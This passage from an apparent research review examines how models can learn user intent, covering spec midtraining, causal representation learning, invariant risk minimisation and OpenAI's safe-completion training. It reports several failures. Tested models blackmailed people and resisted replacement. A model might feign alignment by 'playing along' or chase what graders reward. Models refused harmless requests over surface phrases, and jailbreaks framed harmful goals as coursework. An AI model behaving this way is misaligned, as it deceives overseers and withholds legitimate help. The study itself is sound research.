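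Plain documents also taught the constitution's content better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models get most of their knowledge from documents and learn how to use it from conversations. A model trained on unfamiliar claims in conversations might learn that the assistant makes things up.

The researchers were concerned that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But the models had trained on different amounts of material, and more training could improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other. A gap between the answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think"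 also persisted, even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash. Early midtrained models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After many weeks without a positive result, the team got midtraining to improve results on most of the safety tests, and it often added to the benefit of fine-tuning on conversations.

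### When a few examples contradict the documents

The probability formula implies that documents should matter most when the labels fit several rules equally well. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter and choose each crew by its qualifications and how recently it has worked, never by cost. Another set described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

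They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two rules later disagreed, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a larger model with a more complicated rule.

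Then they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The charter copy now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

The formula roughly predicts this fragility, which Baines and colleagues consider surprising. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules, so only the 164 help to choose between them, and they all favour the profit rule. Suppose the documents make the charter rule 1,000 times as plausible as the profit rule, and each conflicting example is nine times as likely under the profit rule. Four such examples multiply the odds for profit by 9⁴ = 6,561, which outweighs the documents' factor of 1,000. Documents can therefore determine which rule the model learns when the labels fit both equally well, but they have little effect once the labels favour another rule.

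That is a serious limitation for teaching intent, because real labels often favour a shortcut. If annotators wrongly label a few harmless requests containing "blow up" as ones to refuse, those may be the only examples where the phrase and a harmful purpose don't occur together, and their labels favour refusing based on the phrase.

The Qwen models from the email test were somewhat more robust. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the fine-tuning responses with ones that opposed the model spec. Replacing 2% raised the midtrained Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a copy without midtraining. Replacing 20% raised the midtrained copy's rate to 67%, about the same as that of a model with no additional training.

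Midtraining may also protect a behaviour against unrelated later training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) continued training Li and colleagues' Qwen3 models on ordinary instructions. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement, while the midtrained one had lost 39%. This was a single training run.

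### Principles without examples

Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, so they hope a model will also follow the parts of a spec that its examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this by demonstrating five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning and covering the other two only in the midtraining documents. Midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when general descriptions of the two clauses replaced documents that showed clerks applying them, so some of the benefit may come from examples in the documents.

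Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a newer Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 with reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned before answering, its reasoning often included the charter's rules, sometimes quoting the charter documents word for word, but it still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model failed to recall some of the rules or recalled them without following them.

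Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their rewards targeted harmlessness, so they encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment without such rewards. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well, then used reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding. In realistic agent tests, the model did no better on average than one trained on documents about AIs that behave badly, or one trained on neither set of documents. The documents about well-behaved AIs didn't teach the model's own spec, so the experiment doesn't directly test Li and colleagues' method.

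### Learning what developers want to hear

A model could also treat the documents as information about what its developers want to see. In a comment on *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, one reader worried that a model that already has a concept of itself might conclude that it had "better play along for now". One of the researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before the model learns that it is an assistant. But the email tests, which showed the largest improvements, used models that had already been through instruction training, so the worry is most relevant to those results.

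A reward-seeking model might learn from a model spec what will earn a reward, and follow the principles only where it expects someone to check. The o3 experiments on reward-seeking give some reason to take this risk seriously, since the later versions of o3 gave more weight to documents' descriptions of what the grader wanted.

### From a model's values to a user's purpose

These midtraining experiments mostly concern a model's own values and conduct. The cheese models had to generalise a preference, the email agents had to accept being replaced, and the clerks had to apply a rule to facts in the prompt. None of them had to work out why a person was making a request.

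Deliberative alignment comes closer. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded question about untraceable payments for an adult website. o1 decodes it, writes in its reasoning that the user wants to avoid the police, checks the policy and refuses. OpenAI also reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its safety training and at answering XSTest's harmless questions. However, the user states their purpose outright in the encoded message, and the two models differ in more than their safety training.

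The design of the cheese experiment would also work for intent. One copy of a model could train on documents saying that an assistant refuses to help blow up houses because the person asking may want to hurt someone. Another could train on documents saying that the assistant refuses because houses are on a list of forbidden targets. Both would then train on identical labels for houses and balloons. If only the first copy then helped the demolition engineer and refused the arsonist, the documents would have changed what the model learned about purpose from the labels.

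Such documents would have to be right, since the cheese models adopted whichever explanation they were given. A developer would also have to state which purposes matter and how to weigh them when the evidence is mixed, which is harder than explaining a preference for cream cheese. The documents wouldn't teach a model to infer a purpose from a request. Capable models can often do that already and still comply with requests they recognise as harmful, so the documents would mainly need to teach them to act on what they recognise. The Gemma model reasoned about the charter and then chose the cheapest crew, which is a reason to test directly whether the documents achieve this.

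## Can causal representation learning recover intent?

Midtraining documents have to state which purposes matter. Causal representation learning would make that unnecessary if it worked. Its methods are meant to recover the hidden variables that generated raw data, such as text or images, and the causal relations between those variables. If a person's purpose is one of the hidden variables behind a request, such a method could in principle find it without anyone describing it.

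### Hidden variables behind a request

Suppose that three hidden variables lie behind every request: the person's purpose, the topic and the writing style. Purpose influences topic, since someone who wants to destroy a building will probably ask about explosives, and both influence style. The joint probability then splits into three factors:

p(purpose, topic, style) = p(purpose) × p(topic | purpose) × p(style | purpose, topic).

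Each factor is a causal mechanism, a rule for how one variable depends on its direct causes. A mixing function f turns the values of the three variables into the text, x = f(purpose, topic, style). The learner has access to x, but not to the three variables or f.

An intervention replaces one or more of the mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. For example, an intervention on topic replaces p(topic | purpose) with a new rule. The intervention is perfect, or "hard", if the new rule ignores purpose, as when a lottery assigns each person a topic to ask about. It is "soft" if topic still depends on purpose, but in a different way. Each set of mechanisms produces its own environment.

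No method can recover the order or the scale of the hidden variables, because a purpose variable that runs from 0 to 100 describes people just as well as one that runs from 0 to 1. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts the variables as identified if every explanation that fits the data has the true causal graph and the true variables, except that the variables may be in a different order and each may be rescaled separately.

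These results also assume that f is invertible, so that the text determines the purpose exactly. They therefore don't cover requests like the firework question, which different people can ask for different purposes.

### Why unlabelled text is not enough

Suppose for simplicity that purpose (z₁) and style (z₂) are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

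u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The text can be calculated from them just as well as from z₁ and z₂, so a theory in which the u's are the real hidden variables predicts the same texts with the same frequencies. But u₁ is an equal mixture of purpose and style, and we can't tell from any amount of text that it is the wrong variable.

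Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this problem extends beyond the normal distribution. Whenever there are two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many alternative sets of variables mix all of them together and still produce the same data. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

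The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that helps. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may naturally learn the right variables because of such structure. But the learner then depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm, as it does when inferring goals from behaviour.

Causal relations between the hidden variables add another ambiguity. If topic equals purpose plus an independent influence, a learner can describe the same requests using purpose and that influence, without representing topic.

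### What interventions add

A second dataset can distinguish the true variables from the mixed ones. Suppose it comes from a place where people's purposes vary more, so that z₁ has variance 4, and nothing else is different. Only z₁ has changed in the true description, but both variables have changed in the mixed one. u₁ and u₂ now each have variance 2.5, and they are no longer independent, with a correlation of 0.6. If we know that each new dataset changes only one mechanism, we can reject the mixed description.

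von Kügelgen and colleagues extend this reasoning to causally related variables and to nearly any smooth, invertible mixing function. With two hidden variables, it's enough to have ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each variable, as long as the old and new mechanisms don't happen to match in a finely tuned way. With more variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough. The learner doesn't need to know which variable an intervention changed, but does need to know which two environments changed the same one.

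*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removes that last requirement if ordinary data is also available, and gives an algorithm that recovers the variables. Recovering purpose, topic and style this way would take one ordinary dataset and two more for each variable, seven in all.

These results are encouraging, but they rest on demanding assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the number of hidden variables, which nobody knows for requests. Jin and Syrgkanis raise a more practical objection in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023). If the variables are unknown, it isn't clear how anyone could change exactly one of them, and removing the influence of its causes may be impossible.

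They therefore study environments that can differ in many mechanisms at once. In a linear model with suitable noise, a learner can recover the causal graph exactly if it has at least as many sufficiently varied environments as there are hidden variables. But the variables it recovers can still be mixed with some of their causes.

We can see why by adding the person's occupation, o, as a cause of both purpose, p, and topic, t:

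p = a·o + noise

t = b·p + c·o + noise

The coefficients a, b and c can differ between environments. Now replace purpose with p′ = p + o. The equations become

p′ = (a + 1)·o + noise

t = b·p′ + (c − b)·o + noise.

The graph and the predictions are the same, so the data fit p and p′ equally well. If a model learned p′ as its measure of intent, that measure would depend partly on people's jobs. Jin and Syrgkanis call this the surrounded-node ambiguity, which arises when a variable's cause also directly affects everything the variable affects. They prove that it is essentially unavoidable in this setting when the interventions are soft, even if each environment changes only one variable.

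A perfect intervention on purpose would resolve it. Setting a to zero makes p independent of occupation, while p′ still depends on it.

### Intervening on intent

A developer could approximate a perfect intervention by randomly assigning purposes to writers. For example, one writer would have to ask about a house as an arsonist would, and another as a demolition engineer would. Random assignment removes the usual connection between people's purposes and their occupations.

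But the instructions could easily change more than purpose. If everyone must ask about the same house, the developer has also fixed the topic, and the theorems for perfect interventions require only one change per environment. Contrast pairs, which approximate interventions by editing the text, have a similar problem. The writers are also acting, which would change how purpose affects style. A real arsonist would probably conceal the plan, for example, while a paid writer playing one might announce it.

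In this design, the developer assigns the purposes, so they already know the purpose behind each request and can train on it as a label. The identifiability theorems are most useful when nobody knows what changed between environments. Having people write the same request for different purposes could well be worth the money, but mostly because it produces labels that record purposes instead of outcomes.

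A developer could save effort by comparing requests from existing sources, such as a school, a demolition firm and a hacking forum. But these groups differ in purpose, topic and style at once, so the surrounded-node ambiguity could remain.

### When a recovered variable gives wrong predictions

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that identifiability doesn't guarantee that a model will correctly predict the effects of actions. So even if a method recovered a variable that looked like intent, a model built on that variable could get those effects wrong.

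Part of the problem is that one variable can stand for several things. In their stylised example, a unit of LDL cholesterol raises a heart disease score by 2 and a unit of HDL cholesterol lowers it by 1. A model that uses only total cholesterol can fit ordinary data perfectly, and it predicts that an extra unit of the total raises the score by 1/2. That prediction is wrong whether an action adds a unit of LDL or a unit of HDL. A recovered variable for "harmful intent" could similarly combine malice with carelessness, and a warning about danger might change one without affecting the other.

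The failure can occur even if every training environment changed only one variable, because a later action may change several. A guarantee against it would need assumptions about all the actions anyone might take, which go well beyond the environments in the data.

Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that a defender of the model can always say that a failed test wasn't a proper intervention. If an action counts as an intervention only when it produces the predicted result, no experiment can prove the model wrong. They propose stating which actions count. In their example, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on a constitution are both used to try to make a language model more honest, but might or might not be the same intervention.

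The same difficulty arises with intent. A researcher could change the reason stated in a request, change the stored profile of the user, or edit the model's internal estimate of the user. Each is arguably an intervention on intent, but the three could affect refusal differently.

### Invariant risk minimisation

A developer who only wants good decisions may not need to recover every hidden variable. Invariant risk minimisation searches labelled data from several environments for a single predictor that is optimal in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) treats variation between environments as a sign that a feature is unreliable, just as separating X-ray scans by hospital can rule out the metal token as a sign of pneumonia.

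The method learns a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With R_e as the average error in environment e, it solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every environment e.

The linear model from earlier illustrates the constraint. Suppose the purpose feature x_r has mean y in every environment, while the phrase feature x_s has mean y in one environment and y/2 in another. Both features have variance 1 given the label. Least squares on both features gives weights of (1/3, 1/3) in the first environment and (4/9, 2/9) in the second, where the phrase is a weaker cue, so no single pair of weights is optimal in both. With the purpose feature alone, the best weight is 1/2 in each environment, so that rule satisfies the constraint.

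The constrained problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They fix the classifier at w = 1, which simply passes on the output of Φ, and minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

If slightly changing the number that multiplies every prediction would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of the error there isn't zero, and training adds a penalty. The setting λ controls the penalty's weight.

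This version can accept a rule that relies on a shortcut. In the linear model, weights of 2/13 on purpose and 6/13 on the phrase make the slope zero in both environments. The average squared errors are 5/13 and 8/13, for a total of 1. Using purpose alone gives an error of 1/2 in each environment, also for a total of 1. The two rules therefore have the same objective value, although the first relies three times as heavily on the phrase as on the purpose.

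| Rule | Phrase a strong cue | Phrase a weaker cue | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Mostly the phrase | 90% | 79% | 26% |

Adding a third environment with a different correlation would break the tie, because the phrase rule can't make all three slopes zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. The label depends on whether the digit is below five, but it is deliberately wrong a quarter of the time, so a classifier that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training favours colour because it predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough for their method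 to find the stable feature, although their theorem for linear models requires many more. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of the method failed on variations of this task, most clearly when the researchers made colour the stable feature and the digit the unreliable one.

### How many environments would it take?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear setting similar to the one above, the original, constrained method finds the right rule only if there are more environments than unreliable features. Otherwise, the solution that best meets the method's objective uses unreliable features.

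The reason is that changes in several features can cancel out. Suppose two surface features, a phrase and a format, are both correlated with harmful purposes. In one environment the phrase has mean y and the format has mean y/2, and in the other these are swapped. Each feature is unreliable by itself, but their sum has mean 1.5y in both environments. A predictor can therefore use the sum alongside the purpose, with the same weights in both environments. It will satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than a predictor that uses only the purpose, but it will fail in a third environment where neither feature is correlated with purpose.

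Text has very many surface features. If thousands of them correlate with refusal to different degrees in different datasets, the linear result would require thousands of suitably varied datasets. Some of those features may vary together, which would reduce the number of datasets required, but a developer has no obvious way to count the features.

The result for nonlinear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the reliable features on inputs close to the training environments and all features on other inputs. It matches the predictor the developer wants on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, and its penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinary model, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets almost everything wrong. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, not that training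 would find it. However, a neural network is flexible enough to represent one, and the penalty does little to favor a better predictor.

Experiments on images have also been disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms, including invariant risk minimisation, on seven datasets. The researchers hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training on the pooled data, done carefully with a modern network, did as well as the best methods available. On a dataset that includes photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on the hidden environment, while the best previously published result was 84.5%.

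They attribute part of the confusion in earlier work to how researchers choose settings such as λ. A developer has no data from the new environment to guide that choice, so researchers who use the test data to choose settings can make a method look better than it would be in use.

This benchmark is a somewhat indirect test of shortcut removal. In six of the seven datasets, a new environment mostly changes how the images look, while in the coloured digits it changes which features go with which label. So the benchmark gives a developer little reason to expect a general improvement from the method, but it is weaker evidence about cases where a strong shortcut reverses.

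### Does the purpose cause the label?

Another approach is to choose a feature that should be irrelevant, such as style, and require that changing it would not change the prediction. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). Developers rarely have the same request written in two styles, so they must instead check whether the model's predictions on ordinary data show a pattern that any invariant predictor must show. Which pattern to check for depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

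If the label records the writer's actual purpose, which shaped the text, an invariant prediction must be independent of style among requests with the same label. If an annotator chose the label after reading the request, an invariant prediction must be independent of style across all requests, provided that the link between style and label comes from a common cause and not from how the examples were selected.

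Using the wrong condition can produce a worse rule. In the linear model, the label is generated first, and the purpose feature and the phrase both depend on it. They therefore have a correlation of 1/2 overall, but no correlation among examples with the same label. A developer who required the rule's output to be uncorrelated with the phrase overall would reject the rule that uses purpose alone. The linear rules that meet this condition are proportional to x_r − x_s/2, which treats the phrase as evidence of innocence. Their accuracy on the training distribution is 67%, compared with 84% for purpose alone.

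Safety data may not fit neatly into either case. Annotators assign many of the labels after reading the text, but developers also tend to take harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which is a form of selection. A developer would need to know how the dataset was built before choosing a penalty. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy it and still depend on style.

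### A causal reward model

These ideas apply naturally to reward models because they tend to reward length and flattery. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal representation of a reply into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part can affect the reward.

Several training objectives shape the split. One penalises the causal part for carrying more information than it needs. Another requires a decoder to rebuild the original representation from both parts, so neither can discard everything. A second predictor, the adversary, learns to predict the preferred reply from the non-causal part, while the network learns to make the adversary fail.

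They trained the model on preferences about mathematics and dialogue, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. For one test, they planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred dialogue replies in training and 20% of the rejected ones. In the matching test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected replies. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred reply higher.

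| Test data | Standard reward model | Causal reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as training | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other sources | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, same source | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, other sources | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, same source | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, other sources | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The gains on unaltered data are modest, and 62.3% is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The planted phrase makes a much larger difference, lowering the standard model's accuracy on the training source by 11.4 points and the causal model's by 1.7.

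This test is demanding because the training labels strongly favoured the shortcut. A model that chose whichever reply had the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time on the altered training data. The standard model is right only 70.6% of the time when it has to judge unaltered replies by their content.

It isn't clear, however, that the split between causal and non-causal parts produced this result. All the preferences come from one pooled dataset, with no environments or interventions to separate causes from correlations. The adversary strips the non-causal part of anything that predicts the preferred reply, including the planted phrase in the altered data. The causal part must then carry the phrase for the decoder, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. The limit on information may explain much of the result. InfoRM, a competing method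 with such a limit but no split, lost only 4.0 points in the same test.

The causal reward model was also useful for training. A language model trained with it solved 89.6% of mathematics problems from other sources, compared with 83.1% for one trained with the standard reward model and 49.9% for one trained with InfoRM. But a model trained with GoalRM, which contrasts preferred and rejected replies and has no separate non-causal part, solved 88.5%.

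Yang and colleagues show that a reward model can become less sensitive to length and to a stock phrase even when its training doesn't identify either feature. They don't test whether the reward depends on what the user wanted. A reward model could be insensitive to both features and still give higher scores to replies that answer the literal wording of a request.

### The argument from robust agents

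The theorems so far make it seem unlikely that a model would learn the causal structure behind requests from ordinary training, but *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a reason for more optimism. It proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes near-optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model has to be.

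The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose that helping scores 3 points more than refusing under one change to the environment, and 1 point less under another. If the first change happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, a perfect agent switches from refusing to helping as q rises past 1/4, where 3q = 1 − q. An observer can use that switching point to work out the ratio of the two advantages. Repeating this for many changes reveals how the variables that matter to the agent's goal depend on one another.

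This is consistent with the impossibility results, which concern what a learner can infer from limited data. Richens and Everitt instead assume an agent that already handles the changes and work out what it must know. If a language model responded well to requests under every change of wording, topic and population, their theorem would be a good reason to think it had learned how purposes give rise to requests. The theorem doesn't provide a way to train such a model, or to confirm that it can handle untested changes.

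The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, so an agent can be robust in the theorem's sense and still use the shortcut where it is informative. In the linear model, purpose alone gives 84% accuracy in every environment, but an agent that knew the phrase was informative in its current environment could use it and reach 92%. A deployed model usually receives no signal that the people writing to it, or their reasons for asking, have changed.

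What the agent learns also depends on its goal. If the goal is to give people what they want, its causal model must include their purposes wherever these affect the right answer. If the goal is to match the grader's labels, the agent needs a causal model of the grader, including any habit of marking "blow up" as dangerous. Such an agent could adapt to every change in how people word their requests and still refuse to help someone blow up a balloon.

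## What can be learned when the request does not reveal its purpose?

When people with different purposes send the same text, as with OpenAI's firework question, a model that receives only that text cannot treat them differently according to purpose. Even if it refused some of the requests at random, the chance of getting an answer would be the same for every purpose.

Better labels wouldn't help. Suppose a developer somehow learned the true purpose of everyone who sent the question and trained a model to predict it. Let p be the share of senders who mean harm and q the probability of harm that the model predicts. The average loss is

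−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. If 1% of senders mean harm, the best prediction is 1% for every one of them. With natural logarithms, the loss then stays at 0.056 however much data the developer collects. Contrast pairs, written reasons and midtraining face the same limit, because they change how a model uses a request without adding any information to it.

### Ten senders in a thousand

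A model that knows only the probability of each purpose still has to decide what to do. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question in the same context, and 10 of them mean harm. An answer is worth b to each of the other 990 and does harm h for each of the 10. If refusing has no value either way, helping everyone is worth

990b − 10h,

so refusing is better only if h is more than 99 times b. In general, refusing is better if h/b is greater than (1 − p)/p.

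Here h is the extra harm that the answer causes. It is small if the person could easily find the information elsewhere, or would probably fail anyway. Suppose the answer is worth $20 to each harmless sender, which puts the threshold at $1,980. If an attack would do $10 million of damage and the answer raises its chance of success by 1 in 1,000, then h is $10,000 and the model should refuse. If the answer raises the chance by only 1 in 100,000, h is $100 and the model should help. (Money is a crude measure of injury, but any common scale gives the same factor of 99.)

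The probability of a harmful purpose is 1% in both cases, so even a perfect estimate of it wouldn't settle whether to answer. Accuracy at classifying senders wouldn't settle it either, because a model that classified all 1,000 as harmless would be 99% accurate but no use for that decision.

### What context adds

Context helps by dividing senders into groups with different probabilities of meaning harm. Suppose that in 60 of the 1,000 conversations the sender raged about a neighbour in an earlier message, and that 6 of those 60 senders mean harm.

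| Group | Senders | Mean harm | Refuse if h/b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, context ignored | 1,000 | 10 | 99 |
| Angry message | 60 | 6 | 9 |
| No angry message | 940 | 4 | 234 |

If h is 50 times b, a model that ignores the context should answer everyone, for a total value of 490b. A model that uses the context should refuse the 60 and answer the 940, which raises the total to 736b. But it then refuses 54 harmless people with annoying neighbours and still helps 4 dangerous people.

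Context can also mislead a model by making a harmful request look legitimate, as stored personal details did in the earlier experiment with Qwen3-8B. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the revised Spec has several new pages on context, which direct the model to adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request.

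### Asking the user

If the context doesn't make the request's purpose clear, the model can ask. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version OpenAI has since replaced, a model should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

Suppose the model asks all 1,000 senders what the information is for. The 990 give their real, harmless reasons, 5 of the others invent one, and 5 admit the truth or give up. The model then helps everyone who gave a harmless reason. Suppose too that having to answer the question costs each harmless person 5% of the benefit. The total value is

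0.95 × 990b − 5h = 940.5b − 5h.

Asking is then the best option when h is between about 10 and 188 times b. Below that range, the model should answer without asking, and above it, the model should refuse. But if all 10 lie, the model helps the same 1,000 people as it would without asking, and the question only wastes their time.

A question is more useful the more differently harmful and harmless senders answer it, but anyone can easily type a false answer. OpenAI's paper on safe completions notes that attempts to get around safety training often present a harmful goal as security research or coursework, then move from general discussion to operational detail. If a model learned to comply whenever a prompt mentions coursework, anyone could exploit that by mentioning it. Evidence that is harder to fake, such as an employer's verified account, should separate the two groups better.

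The 2025 Spec bases one rule on the worry that users may give false purposes. In its example, a 41-year-old father says he is leaning towards one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the other candidate, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that if it did, anyone could get around the ban on targeted political manipulation by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The father may well be sincere, but the rule has to work for everyone who could send his message.

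Clarifying questions are safer when no answer would lead the model to provide the dangerous content. In another of the Spec's examples, a user wants the Toronto mayor's personal mobile number. The model declines, then offers the public office's contact details or asks what the user wants to contact the mayor about, so that it can suggest an official channel. An honest answer lets the model give better help, and the user can't get the number by lying.

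### Changing the target to the output

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, addresses the same problem by judging the model's output instead of the user's intent. The older method, refusal training, taught a model to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the purpose the prompt implied.

OpenAI illustrates the weakness of refusal training with two detailed versions of the firework question. Both ask for the same specifications for an ignition circuit, but one reads as a technical calculation, while the other begins by asking how to light the charge "at a distance". OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second. The wording changed the apparent purpose, but the information would have been equally useful to a bomb-maker.

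Safe-completion training has two stages. The first is supervised and closely follows deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to choose among three responses instead of two. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse while explaining why and suggesting alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model gives each response a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 0 means a severe or definite violation of the policy and intermediate values mean borderline ones. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. (This h is unrelated to the harm in the earlier example.) A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider goals, for instance with a useful alternative. The reward is the product,

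r = h × s.

Some invented scores for the firework question show which responses this favours.

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Some of the specifications | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance, with sources for the details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero however helpful it is, and a stock refusal scores very low even though it is safe. GPT-5's actual response resembled the last row. It declined to give the specifications, pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

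OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test used to be whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques.

### Results by apparent intent

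OpenAI ran two comparisons. The controlled one used a pair of models built like o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent, rated each response safe or unsafe, and scored helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table compares the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained one.

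| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

GPT-5 was also more helpful than o3 in all three categories. The result for dual-use prompts in the controlled pair matters most here, because those prompts don't reveal their purpose and the two models differed only in safety training. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, however, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart.

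The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, which the training also rewarded. A bare refusal scores 1, a response that educates the user about safety scores 2, and one that offers helpful alternatives scores 3. The helpfulness averages also include only responses that the grader judged safe, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of responses.

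Human reviewers provide a useful check, since they didn't see OpenAI's policy. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the controlled safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%.

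The mistakes that the safe-completion models did make were usually less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

All the intent categories come from the prompt alone, and OpenAI acknowledges that its classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts malicious. The results therefore describe how models respond to requests that look benign, ambiguous or malicious. Nobody checked what the senders wanted, and the text could not have shown it when people with different purposes sent identical prompts.

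### Does this avoid judging intent?

Safe-completion training arguably replaces an unlearnable target with a learnable one. If two people send the same text for different purposes, labels that record their purposes will contradict each other. Labels for whether a given response is safe need not conflict, because the grader can see both the request and the response. A cover story also matters less, since bomb instructions work just as well if the person who asked for them claimed to be a student.

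Whether a detail is harmful depends on what people are likely to do with it. When OpenAI measured how serious its models' mistakes were, its grader had to assess the likelihood of harm as well as its severity. "Meaningful facilitation" also depends on who might be trying to do what.

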